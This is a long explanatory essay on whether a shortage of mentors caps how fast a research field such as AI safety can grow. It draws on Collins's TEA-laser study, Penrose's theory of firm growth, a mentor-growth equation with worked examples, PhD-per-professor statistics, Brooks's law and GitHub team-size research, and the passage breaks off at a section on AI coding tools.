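# Do too few mentors limit how fast a research field can grow?

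## What the mentor-scarcity claim says and where it comes from

The mentor-scarcity claim is that a young research field can grow only as fast as its few experienced members can teach newcomers, no matter how many people apply or how much money funders offer. Newcomers can learn part of the work from textbooks and papers. On a common view, they learn the rest from a mentor, meaning a researcher experienced enough to choose problems and supervise other people's research. A mentor can look after only a few newcomers at once, and a newcomer needs years to become a mentor.

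People now make this claim about AI safety, the field that works on keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. People in the field want it to grow within a few years because the technology they study is changing quickly. If becoming a mentor takes longer than that, today's recruits will not train anyone in time, and how big the field can get will depend largely on how many people can already teach.

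MATS Research recently made the mentor-scarcity claim in *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*. MATS Research runs a fellowship in which newcomers to AI safety do a project under a mentor, and in the last quarter of 2025 it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that technical organisations lack senior people to supervise juniors, and that even where there is money to hire, each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality suffers. MATS Research describes its findings as impressions and did not count anything. It raises donations for a mentoring programme, so it has some stake in the answer.

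### A ceiling or a cost

The claim has a strong form and a weak one, and people switch between them without saying so. In the strong form, each mentor can train only a certain number of people. Newcomers beyond that number do not become competent researchers at all, and neither more money nor more applicants will help until there are more mentors. This is mentor-limited growth in the strict sense, and its rate depends only on the number of trainees per mentor and how long a trainee takes to become a mentor.

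In the weak form of the claim, mentor scarcity does not cap a field's growth. The field can take in people faster than its mentors can comfortably train them, but the trainees learn less, or the mentors get less of their own research done.

The difference matters to funders. A funder who believes the strong form should stop paying for extra places and look for mentors. A funder who believes the weak form has to weigh the loss of quality against the gain from growth, and may find the loss acceptable. As an invented example, if a field doubles its staff and the average researcher's useful output falls by a fifth, the field still produces 60 per cent more than before. This calculation overstates the benefit of fast growth if a few excellent results account for most of a field's value, or if poor work misleads others. But arguing that growth lowers quality is different from arguing that growth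 is impossible. Taken literally, the MATS Research remark about quality suffering is the weak form.

### Why research might need mentors

One reason is tacit knowledge, which is skill that is hard to write down and that people learn by working beside someone who has it. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins found an unusually clear case in the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure, well above the pressure at which earlier gas lasers could run. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it early in 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, interviewed people at each, and later visited the North American laboratories from which the technique had come. The laser suited his purpose because it was easy to tell whether one worked.

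Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory that already had a working one. Go-betweens who had never built the laser were no help, even when they had all the details, and people twice told Collins of failed attempts to learn from one.

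The details missing from the documents were often trivial. In Physics Today's *Q&A Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example of where to put a heavy capacitor. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold it close to the top electrode. People working from the circuit diagram naturally stood it on the bench, which made the connecting lead too long and its inductance (its resistance to rapid changes in current) too high for the laser to work. The experts also didn't always know which details mattered. One source laboratory handed out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A laboratory that took this seriously could not make the electrodes, while an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

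Teaching also made demands on the teachers, and this part of the study comes closest to the mentor-scarcity claim. The British laboratory that was the main source for the others became harder to approach as enquiries became a burden. One of the laser's inventors reported that conferences and lectures had halted his development programme for a year.

Still, the study gives only limited support to the claim. The learners were working scientists, and most of them got what they needed from visits and calls rather than years of apprenticeship. Rivalry explains some of their trouble, since scientists would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing. Collins himself calls the case untypical because the field was new, so nobody had learned the skill as a student, and because the work was experimental. He showed that personal contact mattered, but he did not measure how many learners one expert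 can serve, which the strong form of the claim depends on.

Tacit knowledge can also shrink. Collins (2001) later defined it as what scientists can pass on by personal contact but "cannot be, or have not been" set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. Whatever falls under "have not been" somebody may yet write down. Even in 1974 he could point to a new article on the TEA laser with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. (The American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning the authors.)

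The other reason for needing mentors is research taste, the ability to judge which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. MATS Research calls it perhaps the most essential and elusive skill, and includes in it the ability to scope a project sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance. The argument is that newcomers need a mentor's feedback to develop it. Newcomers whose projects fail after six months often cannot tell whether they chose a bad problem or executed it poorly, whereas someone who has watched many projects can often recognise a bad problem in the first week. Taste also takes time to show. Some of the employers MATS Research interviewed found three-month projects too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. This is equally consistent with taste taking a long time to acquire and with mentors mostly recognising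 it in people who already have it.

### Penrose on the growth of firms

The economist Edith Penrose made this argument about companies in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), before it was applied to research. Kor and Mahoney (2004), in *Edith Penrose's (1959) Contributions to the Resource-based View of Strategic Management*, quote her premise that a management team is a collection of people "who have had experience in working together". A firm cannot hire that experience from outside. New managers gain it only on the job, and existing managers have to take time from their other work to bring them in and train them. The existing managers therefore limit how many new ones the firm can absorb in any one period. Once the newcomers have settled in, they free some of that time and can help with the next intake, so Penrose's limit applies to a firm's rate of growth but not to its eventual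 size.

Both forms of the mentor-scarcity claim already appear in Penrose's work. According to Mahoney's lecture slides, *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach* (2009), she held that managers create a "fundamental and inescapable limit" to a firm's expansion at any time. She also held that a firm becomes less efficient if it expands faster than its people can gain experience with one another, which it could hardly do if the limit were inescapable. She most likely meant a limit on efficient growth. Kor and Mahoney read her this way, as arguing that there is a best rate for growing profitably.

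Later researchers turned this into a testable proposition, the "Penrose effect". According to *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context*, a firm cannot grow fast in consecutive periods and stay effective, so firms with foresight slow down after a period of fast growth. *Can companies grow too fast?*, a research summary from the business school Esade, attributes the effect to limited attention, because managers who are busy copying good practices to new sites have less time to maintain them at the old ones. Fred Brooks's maxim that adding people to a late software project makes it later applies much the same idea to a single team.

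People in AI safety make nearly the same argument. In April 2024, the AI company Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, said management capacity was likely the bottleneck on its growth. A comment under *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* quotes the passage.

That was one team inside one company, however, which is the setting Penrose had in mind. Her limit depends on experience that exists only inside the firm, so no outsider can bring it. In a research field, people trained in a neighbouring field may arrive with much of what a mentor needs, which has no close equivalent in her argument. On the other hand, when a firm outgrows its managers, the effect eventually shows in its profits, whereas a field has no comparable measure and could take in badly trained people for years before anyone was sure of it.

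### Absorptive capacity

People who make the claim often say that a field lacks "absorptive capacity". The term comes from business research, where Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined it differently, as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. As one illustration, they cited an experiment in which students who already knew Pascal learned a second programming language, LISP, much more effectively than students for whom LISP was the first.

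Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could simply buy the ability to use outside knowledge by hiring, because much of what its staff need to know is tacit and specific to the firm. They cited findings that new technical staff take considerable time to fit in. They also thought the ability builds on itself, so a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving area may never catch up, a condition they called "lockout".

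*Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines* reports that over 10,000 papers, chapters and books have since cited the term, interpreting it in many ways. Cohen and Levinthal applied it to firms absorbing knowledge, but in discussions of research fields it has come to mean the rate at which a field or organisation can turn new people and money into useful work. In both senses, what a group already has determines how much more it can take in. The Pascal result raises a difficulty for the strong form of the mentor-scarcity claim. If related knowledge makes learning so much easier, a physicist or a software engineer should need far less of a mentor's time than a beginner, and the number of trainees per mentor will depend on what the trainees already know.

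### Four limits that look alike

Someone who says a field "can't absorb more people" may mean any of four shortages, which need different remedies. The mentor-scarcity claim is about only one of them, a shortage of training capacity.

| Limit | What is short | What one would see if it were binding |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to train | Mentors' time | Good applicants with funding find no one to supervise them. When mentors take on more, the trainees' work gets worse. |
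| Posts | Jobs for people who have finished training | People who have trained and done good work leave the field for want of a job, while mentors still have room. |
| Capacity to judge | Time and skill to assess applicants, proposals and results | Places or grants go unused while applications pile up. Many of the people turned away later prove as good as those accepted. |
| Money | Funds for salaries, stipends and equipment | Mentors are willing and candidates chosen, but the budget is missing. When money comes, more good work follows without a fall in quality. |

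AI safety shows signs of more than one kind of shortage. MATS Research heard from some larger organisations that clearly had the capacity to grow but were stopped by internal headcount rules, which is a shortage of posts. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a survey of published material on hiring in the field, describes too little capacity to assess applications. It reports that fellowship staff have thousands of applications and very little time for each, and that only a few dozen people worldwide award AI safety grants, too few for the field's needs. It also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. If "room" includes willing mentors, then mentors' time is not what limits those programmes. Either too few applicants are good enough or reviewers fail to spot those who are.

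The limits can also worsen one another, which makes them harder to tell apart. According to MATS Research, organisations short of supervisors hire only people who need little supervision. A bad hire would use up scarce senior time, so they want strong evidence first, ideally a recommendation from a trusted colleague who has worked with the candidate. A shortage of training capacity then looks from outside like a shortage of judgement, and vouching for candidates takes up the same senior people's time. A shortage of money can similarly look like a shortage of mentors. A senior researcher who has no time to supervise might find it if a grant paid for someone else to do the administrative work.

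Interviews will not show which limit is binding, because the people interviewed see a queue of applicants and a full diary in every case. Better evidence comes from cases where one of the four limits changed suddenly and the others did not, as when a government doubles a research budget or a university loses its professors. Even then, counting researchers is not enough to test the strong form of the claim. Fast growth counts against it only if the newcomers' work was good, and slow growth supports it only if there were jobs and money for the people whom mentors could have trained.

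## The arithmetic of growth limited by mentors

In its strong form, the mentor-scarcity claim implies a maximum growth rate. Suppose that money, posts and good applicants are all plentiful and only mentors are scarce. The fastest steady growth then depends on five quantities:

- s is the number of trainees per mentor, meaning how many newcomers one mentor supervises at the same time.
- T is the length of training in years.
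- D is the number of further years before a graduate starts to mentor, so T + D is the time to mentor.
- q is the share of trainees who ever become mentors.
- a is the share of mentors who stop mentoring each year, because they retire, change field or no longer want trainees.

A mentor has s places and each trainee occupies one for T years, so the mentor takes on s/T new trainees a year. With four places and a five-year doctorate, that is 0.8 a year. A share q of them will become mentors, so each year that a mentor teaches eventually adds q·s/T mentors to the field.

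These new mentors arrive late, though. The people who become mentors this year started training T + D years ago, when the field had fewer mentors to teach them. If the number of mentors has grown at a steady rate r, the number back then was today's number multiplied by e^(−r(T + D)), where e is the constant 2.718. This year's new mentors, per existing mentor, therefore come to q·s/T multiplied by the same fraction. They first have to replace the share a who stop, and whatever is left over is growth:

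r + a = (q·s/T) · e^(−r(T + D))

Since r appears on both sides, the easiest way to solve the equation is to try values of r until the two sides are equal. Growth compounds continuously, so an r of 0.42 means growth of 52 per cent over a year. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by r.

Researchers who study science have used equations like this for decades. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (Vitanov and Ausloos, 2012) describes a version of the physicist Derek Price's growth model in which the rate of new important publications depends on how many there were a fixed number of years earlier. *On One Aspect of Science Policy Based on An Uncertain Model* (Lee and Leitmann, 1997) models people instead of papers. Teaching scientists produce new scientists, some of whom become teachers, and some existing teachers leave. This model includes no delay.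 Without a delay, the equation above would become r = q·s/T − a.

### Two worked examples

The inputs below are illustrative. The first column resembles a field that trains people through doctorates, and the second resembles one that relies on short fellowships.

| | Doctoral style | Fellowship style |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees per mentor (s) | 4 | 4 |
| Training (T) | 5 years | 6 months |
| Further time before mentoring (D) | 3 years | 18 months |
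| Share who become mentors (q) | 25% | 15% |
| Mentors who stop each year (a) | 3% | 10% |
| Growth rate (r) | 0.078 | 0.42 |
| Doubling time | 8.9 years | 20 months |

In the doctoral case, q·s/T is 0.25 × 4 ÷ 5, or 0.2. The delay factor over the eight years it takes to become a mentor is e^(−0.078 × 8), or about 0.54. The right side of the equation is therefore 0.108, which matches the left side, 0.078 + 0.03. In the fellowship case, q·s/T is 1.2 and the delay factor over two years is 0.43, so both sides are about 0.52.

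The delay cuts both fields' growth by more than half. Without it, the doctoral field would grow at a rate of 0.17 and double in about four years.

A new field also has to wait before it grows. In the doctoral example, a field that begins with ten mentors and no trainees gains no new mentors for eight years, and can expect to lose about two of the ten in that time. The equation describes steady growth, which begins only after trainees have started to become mentors.

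The fellowship field grows fast because the example assumes that someone with two years in the field can supervise as well as someone with eight. This is the most questionable assumption. If fellows need another five years of research before they can mentor, and nothing else changes, the doubling time rises from 20 months to about three years.

The equation slightly understates the maximum growth rate in one respect. In the equation, each mentor starts s/T trainees every year, but a new mentor with four empty places could fill them all at once. If every mentor always kept every place full, the growth rate would be about 0.09 in the doctoral example and about 0.45 in the fellowship example. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

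### Which input matters most

Halving or doubling one input at a time, and leaving the rest alone, gives these doubling times:

| Change | Doctoral style | Fellowship style |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 years | 20 months |
| Halve the training time (T) | 4.7 years | 13 months |
| Double trainees per mentor (s), or double the share who become mentors (q) | 5.7 years | 14 months |
| Halve the further time before mentoring (D) | 8.1 years | 16 months |
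| Halve the share of mentors who stop (a) | 8.1 years | 19 months |

Training time matters most because it enters the equation twice. Halving it lets each mentor take on twice as many people a year, and those people also finish sooner. This holds only if people with half the training are just as likely to become mentors, which a funder should not take for granted.

Doubling s has the same effect as doubling q, because only their product matters. A field whose mentors can't take more trainees could therefore grow just as fast by persuading more of its graduates to supervise. Neither change doubles the growth rate, because the faster a field grows, the smaller it was, relative to its present size, when today's new mentors began training. In the doctoral example, the rate rises from 0.078 to 0.121.

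Raising q means more time spent supervising and less time for research, which the table doesn't show. Intriligator and Smith (1966), in *Some Aspects of the Allocation of Scientific Effort Between Teaching and Research*, asked how a country should divide its new science PhDs between careers in teaching and research. One of the cases they worked through was how to reach a given scientific capability in the least time. Most researchers do some of both, and as Lee and Leitmann point out, the two activities support each other as well as compete for time.

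### When mentors come from outside

So far every new mentor has come up through the field's own training. With lateral entry, some of them arrive already trained as researchers in another field. Suppose that these entrants can mentor at once, and let m be the number who arrive each year as a share of existing mentors. The equation becomes:

r + a = (q·s/T) · e^(−r(T + D)) + m

The new term has no delay. If m is 10 per cent, the growth rate in the doctoral example rises from 0.078 to 0.137, and the field doubles in five years instead of nine. To sustain this rate, the number of entrants has to grow with the field.

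Suppose a doctoral-style field of 100 mentors is already growing steadily, and 20 outside mentors join each year for five years. At the end it has about 240 mentors, compared with 147 from training alone. For the first three years after the outside mentors stop joining, the field grows at only about 4 per cent a year, slower than before they came, because their trainees are not yet ready to mentor and the number of new mentors each year still reflects the field's earlier, smaller size. Growth then returns to roughly its old rate, but the field stays about 45 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been.

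Lateral entry therefore temporarily lets the field grow faster than its supply of mentors would otherwise allow, and leaves it permanently larger. During those five years, growth depends mostly on how many outsiders are willing to come, which money and posts can influence. An observer might conclude from that period alone that mentors had never been a constraint, or from the next three years alone that they were a severe one.

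The supply of outsiders has limits too. Vitanov and Ausloos describe a model by Bruckner, Ebeling and Scharnhorst in which each field gains young scientists through education, loses people to retirement and exchanges researchers with its neighbours, so anyone who moves into one field is lost to another. For a small field next to a large one, this limit matters little for a long time, because 20 people a year would add 20% to a field of 100 but take only 0.04% of a field of 50,000.

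The more doubtful assumption is that entrants can mentor immediately. An experienced physicist who moves into a new field knows how to run a project but may not yet know which of the field's problems are worth pursuing. If learning this takes a year or two, entrants still become mentors much sooner than doctoral students would, and most of the benefit remains.

### How many researchers a professor trains

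Universities publish figures that allow a rough check on s and T. *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings* (Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue, 2013) borrows the "basic reproductive number" from epidemiology, where it means the number of people one infected person goes on to infect. In the paper, it means the number of PhDs one professor graduates over a career. The calculation divides the number of PhDs graduating each year by the number of tenured and tenure-track faculty (those in permanent posts or on probation for one), then multiplies the result by the length of a career. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* (Roy, Velasco and Edwards, 2024) takes that length to be 20 years.

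Larson and colleagues obtained 7.8 for US engineering. Roy and colleagues repeated the calculation for 2006 to 2021 and found an average of 8.1, with most of the rise coming before 2015. The figure ranged from 2.5 in architectural engineering to 17.3 in environmental engineering, though some of this variation is an artefact of how universities classify their departments. When they pooled the civil and environmental categories, they got 6.3.

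An average of 7.8 PhDs over 20 years is about 0.4 a year, so if a doctorate takes five years, the average engineering professor has only about two doctoral students at a time. With s at 2 instead of 4, the doubling time in the doctoral example rises from 9 years to nearly 17. But this average doesn't measure how many students professors could supervise, because it includes professors who supervise nobody, and many of the others may lack the grants to pay for as many students as they could handle.

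Engineering shows no sign of being short of mentors. If the number of posts stays constant, each professor needs one successor, so only one of the 7.8 graduates, or 12.8 per cent, can have the job. In the growth equation, with r at zero and 5 per cent of professors leaving each year (as a 20-year career implies), q must be 0.05 ÷ 0.39, which is also 12.8 per cent. In the worked examples q was an input that described the trainees, but in a mature field it depends on the number of vacancies, however capable the graduates are.

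Ghaffarzadegan and Xu (2018) model the US faculty in *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering professors*. In their model, jobs open only when people leave or universities add positions, so training more PhDs does not create any openings.

An article in Discover objected that Larson and colleagues treat every PhD graduate as someone who wants to be a professor, when many choose other work. Larson and colleagues had acknowledged this but did not estimate how many do. The objection weakens the claim that universities train too many PhDs, but it hardly affects whether a shortage of mentors limits growth. Roy and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than half of graduate students wanted a long-term academic career. Even if only half the graduates compete, nearly four people are still available for each post. Ghaffarzadegan, Hawley and colleagues (2014),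 in *A Note on PhD Population Growth in Biomedical Sciences*, estimated a similar ratio for biomedicine, with about one tenure-track position for every 6.3 PhD graduates.

Mature fields run short of posts before they run short of mentors, because the number of trained people usually grows faster than the number of posts. Suppose half of all engineering PhDs were willing and able to become professors three years after graduating. Universities would have to double their engineering faculty about every eleven years to employ them all. A young field whose funders are eager to create posts might keep up for a while, and a shortage of mentors could limit its growth only during that time.

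The reproductive number doesn't measure how fast a field grows, however. Over a whole career, a mentor in the doctoral example above produces 6.7 new mentors, and one in the fellowship example produces 12. That is less than twice as many, but the fellowship field grows more than five times as fast because each generation takes two years instead of eight. People who want a field to grow quickly should therefore consider how long trainees take to become mentors as carefully as how many people each mentor trains.

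### How many students mathematicians train

Faculty averages hide the differences between mentors. The Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of who supervised whose doctorate, shows these differences for individual mathematicians. Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, took its records of 114,666 people and analysed the 7,259 who graduated between 1900 and 1960, whose records are the most reliable.

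They found that two groups of mathematicians fit the data well. Those they call "have-nots" trained an average of 0.47 students over their careers, and the "haves" trained 9.8. Neither average changed systematically over the 60 years, but the share of mathematicians who were "haves" changed dramatically with the two world wars, the start of the Cold War and large increases in academic funding.

This is what the strong form of the claim would predict. Money and events changed how many mathematicians became regular mentors, which corresponds roughly to q, but not how many students each of them trained. Custom could also explain why the number of students per mentor didn't change, if departments kept dividing up students in the same way.

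The spread of the numbers also counts against a hard limit. If a mentor could train only so many people, many mathematicians should have totals just below the maximum. Instead, the curve that Malmgren and colleagues fitted declines gradually and implies about one "have" in eight trained 20 students or more. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Graph structure* lists one person with 176 students. These are career totals, so long careers explain some of the difference, but a single value of s for everyone still seems unlikely.

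The same page allows a check on q. About a quarter of the people in the database have at least one recorded student, the same share as in the doctoral example. The true share who supervise is probably higher, because the records are incomplete and some recent graduates may yet supervise. But about two fifths of those who did supervise had only one student, so many of them contribute little to growth.

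Malmgren and colleagues then asked whose students went on to train many students of their own. They compared the real records with randomised family trees, in which each mathematician kept the same number of students but the links between supervisors and students were shuffled. Students of mathematicians who trained fewer than three people went on to train 37 per cent more students than expected. Among mathematicians who trained ten or more, students from the first third of the mentor's career trained 29 per cent more than expected, and those from the last third trained 31 per cent fewer.

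One explanation is that students do better when a mentor has more time for each of them, and that prolific mentors give each student less attention over time. If so, q falls as s rises. But students choose their supervisors, and Malmgren and colleagues suggest that students who hoped to train many others may have sought out prolific mentors early in the mentors' careers. Records of who taught whom cannot separate the two explanations.

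### What the equation leaves out

The equation takes s as given, and so assumes the strong form of the claim. Under the weak form, mentors in the doctoral example could take eight trainees instead of four, and the field would still grow faster as long as more than 12.5 per cent of trainees, half the original share, became mentors. Some evidence on whether q would stay above that level comes from German universities after 1933. The equation also counts poor mentors the same as good ones, so a field could grow as predicted while the quality of its research declined with each generation.

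Mentors are also not interchangeable. Roy and colleagues report that nearly 80 per cent of the tenure-track faculty hired between 2011 and 2020 had trained at 20 per cent of US universities. A field's growth may depend on a small fraction of its mentors if those universities teach better, but not if employers are only following reputation.

Vitanov and Ausloos also note that random fluctuations become very important in new fields with only a few researchers. In the equation, 3 per cent of mentors leave each year, but a field with ten mentors loses nobody in most years, and when one does leave, the field loses a tenth of its capacity to train.

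The equation also assumes that newcomers learn only from mentors. When trainees teach one another, a mentor can look after more of them, which would raise s. A good textbook or software tool can shorten training, which would lower T. A field that wrote down more of what it knew could therefore raise the limit on its growth. Some knowledge may also reach newcomers without mentors. Vitanov and Ausloos describe a model in which published papers draw new researchers into a field directly. In other models, ideas spread like a disease, from anyone who knows them to anyone who doesn't, and researchers have fitted one of these models to the spread of Feynman diagrams among physicists.

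## Software teams and Brooks's law

Software teams also have to train newcomers, and the work lost to training shows within weeks or months. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that this loss can cancel the benefit of hiring. His maxim that adding people to a late project makes it later is known as Brooks's law.

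Brooks gave three reasons why adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project, and the experienced people who teach them do less of their own work. The team also has to redivide the remaining work among more people, which wastes some of what it has already done and lengthens the testing of the finished product. Finally, more people have to keep one another informed. If everyone in a team of n people has to coordinate with everyone else, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of three has 3 pairs and a team of nine has 36.

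Only the first reason concerns mentors. If the other two cause most of the delay, Brooks's law is weak evidence that a shortage of mentors limits growth.

### Brooks's example

Brooks imagined a job that managers estimate at 12 man-months, where a man-month is the work one person does in a month. Three people have four months to do it and should finish a quarter each month, but the first quarter takes them two months. If the managers misjudged only that quarter, 9 man-months remain with two months left. Finishing on time would take four and a half people, so the managers add two.

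One of the original three spends the third month training the two newcomers, so only two people do planned work that month, and 7 man-months of work remain at the end of it. Five trained people cannot finish that work in one month, and dividing the job again has added to it. Brooks concluded that the product would be just as late as if nobody had joined.

Training alone doesn't produce this result. Without help, the original three would finish at the end of the fifth month. The team of five, with 7 man-months of work left after the third month, would need another 1.4 months and finish more than two weeks earlier. The newcomers would bring no benefit only if redividing the work, testing and communication took another 3 man-months, a quarter of the original estimate. Brooks gave no figure for the time these would take.

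The example also sets no limit on trainees per mentor, and the strong form of the mentor-scarcity claim depends on such a limit. Brooks did count the time lost to training, and calculated that this alone would require the manager to add four people instead of two to meet the deadline. But this works only if one person can train four newcomers in the same month as easily as two.

Managers use "ramp-up" to mean the period when a newcomer takes up more of the team's work time than he or she contributes. In Brooks's example, the ramp-up for two newcomers lasts a month and uses one man-month of the team's work, which the newcomers then make up in half a month. Counting only training, hiring them speeds up any project with more than six weeks left and delays any project with less.

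Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick later simulated software projects and came to a similar conclusion. In their model, adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but did not always make it later. Brooks discussed their work in the 1995 edition of his book and accepted that adding people early is much safer than adding them near the end. He had introduced the law in 1975 with the words "oversimplifying outrageously".

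### Later than what?

In *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, the software engineer Steve McConnell (1999) wrote that he had often repeated the law but no longer believed it. His main objection was that managers rarely know how late a project is. He cited a survey in which the average business software project overran its schedule by 120 per cent. A team that thinks it is three weeks from finishing may be six months away, long enough for newcomers to become useful. When the project misses its revised date, people blame the newcomers, although nobody knows when it would have finished without them.

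Brooks's own numbers support this objection. He also considered the case where the managers had underestimated the whole job as badly as the first quarter. Then 18 man-months of work remain after two months, and the original three people would finish at the end of the eighth month. To meet the deadline, the manager would have to add six people. Brooks was sure that adding them would make the project finish later than leaving the three alone, but he left the calculation as an exercise for the reader.

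Even if all three original members spend a month on training and do nothing else, nine people then finish the 18 man-months of work in two months, at the end of the fifth month instead of the eighth. The finish would slip to the end of the eighth month only if redividing the work and communicating wasted 27 man-months, more than the whole job requires.

McConnell also thought that Brooks had exaggerated how much training newcomers need. In Brooks's example, they need a month to catch up on two months' work by three people, which McConnell called "absurdly conservative". With two weeks' training, the five would finish only a few days late. McConnell based this on experience and measured nothing. He accepted that every project eventually reaches a point after which adding people does harm, but argued that this point comes later than Brooks's law implies.

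About twenty years later Bertrand Meyer, a professor of software engineering, wrote in Communications of the ACM that the law describes bad management. He preferred a result from McConnell's 2006 book on cost estimation, which surveyed several published studies and cost models. They agree that managers can shorten a project's most efficient schedule by paying for more staff, but by at most 25 per cent, however much they spend. Meyer does not attribute this limit to training. The result also concerns staffing in general, whereas Brooks, as Meyer acknowledges, was writing only about projects that were already late.

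Data from real projects suggest that large teams may add defects and expense rather than delay. QSM, a company that sells software estimation tools, compared large-team projects in its database with the industry average. Its paper *An Empirical Examination of Brooks' Law* reports that the large teams did not take notably longer, and were slightly faster on projects below 100,000 lines of code. However, their software had more defects than average, and it cost about three times as much at 50,000 lines of code and almost eight times as much at a million.

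This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding people late, because some of the teams may have been large from the start. QSM also suspects that some of the projects were already in trouble, so their problems may have been a cause of the large teams as well as a result. Still, a manager who looked only at delivery dates would have missed most of the cost.

### Output and team size on GitHub

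Researchers have since looked for Brooks's law in the records of GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) selected 201 open-source projects that together had over 100,000 developers and over 3 million commits (recorded changes to the code). Most GitHub projects are tiny, so they sampled from ten bands of team size, from two people to more than a thousand. They measured output per person in eight ways, including the number of commits and lines changed.

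On all eight measures, people in larger teams produced less. Doubling a team was associated with 22 to 30 per cent less output per person when Gote and colleagues controlled for how many colleagues' code each person edited and how much of their editing was to other people's code. Without those controls, their figures imply a fall of 13 to 21 per cent. Even with a 30 per cent fall per person, a doubled team would produce 40 per cent more in total.

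Other studies of GitHub had found the opposite, that people in larger teams produce more. Gote and colleagues suggest that these studies included too many small teams. As a small team grows, its members edit more of one another's code, which tends to go with producing more. In a sample of mostly small teams, this can hide the negative effect of team size.

Two groups at ETH Zurich disagreed about how a software team's output changes with its size. Didier Sornette's group found that output usually grows faster than team size, and Ingo Scholtes's group found that it grows more slowly. In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) applied each group's method to the other's projects and found that the answer depended more on the method than on the projects. Scholtes's method showed output growing more slowly than team size in 130 of Sornette's 159 projects, and Sornette's method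 showed it growing faster in 55 of Scholtes's 58.

Both methods were biased. Sornette's group discarded statistically weak results, which removed many cases where team size made little difference. Scholtes's group included each project's first months on GitHub, when a few founders often upload code they wrote earlier, which makes small teams look extremely productive. After Gut and Goldman corrected both problems and pooled the projects, output still grew faster than team size in about 85 per cent of them by one method and about 37 per cent by the other.

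The early uploads may also have affected the 2022 result. Gote and colleagues excluded unusually large commits to prevent this, but when Gut and Goldman added a similar filter to Scholtes's method, the bias remained. They did not rerun the 2022 analysis.

Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) reran its main parts in *Oops!...I did it again*, using ten projects and four different programs for extracting the data. With all four, output per person fell as teams grew, but the size of the fall was much less certain. Their estimates imply that when a team doubles, each person makes about 30 per cent fewer commits, but scores 51 to 57 per cent lower on a measure of how much mental effort the changes required. On that measure, a doubled team would produce slightly less in total than the original team. The original data for the same ten projects imply a fall of only about 22 per cent.

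The explanation for the conflicting studies also became less certain. With three of the programs, people who edited the code of more colleagues produced more, as Gote and colleagues had found. With the fourth, they produced less, probably because that program cannot record who edited whose code and Hoess and colleagues had to use a cruder measure.

On balance, this evidence supports Brooks on the direction of the effect, but none of it separates the effect of training newcomers from other causes. In open-source projects, anyone who contributes code counts as a team member, and a popular project attracts many people who make one small change and never return. These people lower the average output per person without slowing anyone down. Measuring how much mentoring reduces experienced developers' output requires data on those developers.

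### What experienced engineers give up

*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) uses such data from a large American online retailer. Before the pandemic, some of the retailer's software engineers sat in the same building as their whole team, while others belonged to teams split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. When the offices closed in 2020, everyone worked from home, so any difference between the two groups that sitting together had caused should have shrunk.

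At this firm, colleagues have to review code before it goes live, and managers ask senior reviewers to explain their reasoning so that the author learns. In about 70 per cent of reviews, the reviewer has been at the firm longer than the author. While the offices were open, engineers who sat with their teams received 23.9 per cent more comments on each piece of code than those who did not. Most of this difference disappeared when the offices closed, and Emanuel and colleagues estimate that sitting together had raised feedback by 18.3 per cent. New and young engineers gained the most.

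The engineers seem to have learned from the feedback. The firm later required three days a week in the office, which brought some teams back together while others remained scattered. Serious bugs occurred in 3.5 per cent of changes on average, and engineers on the reunited teams became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce them. Newer and younger engineers improved about twice as much as the average. Engineers who had spent longer on teams that sat together also continued to write better code after everyone switched to working from home.

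Before the pandemic, experienced engineers who sat with their teams wrote less code than those on scattered teams. The gap closed when the offices shut and widened again when they reopened. In an earlier version of the paper, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023) reported that engineers, especially experienced ones, write more programs when they are not sitting near junior colleagues, which suggests that teaching is at least part of the reason. Conversation and interruptions might also explain some of the gap, since sitting near anyone can be distracting.

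This is good evidence for the weak form of the mentor-scarcity claim. The experienced engineers gave more help and got less of their own work done, but nothing in the study suggests that they had reached a maximum. How much help they gave also depended on where people worked. A ten-minute walk between buildings reduced feedback as much as being several states apart. When a team that sat together hired one remote member, even the people who still sat side by side gave one another much less feedback, perhaps because team meetings moved online. An organisation might therefore get more teaching from the same mentors by changing where people sit.

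### When AI writes the code

AI coding tools have changed how experienced engineers spend their time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues normally review before they are added to the shared code. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

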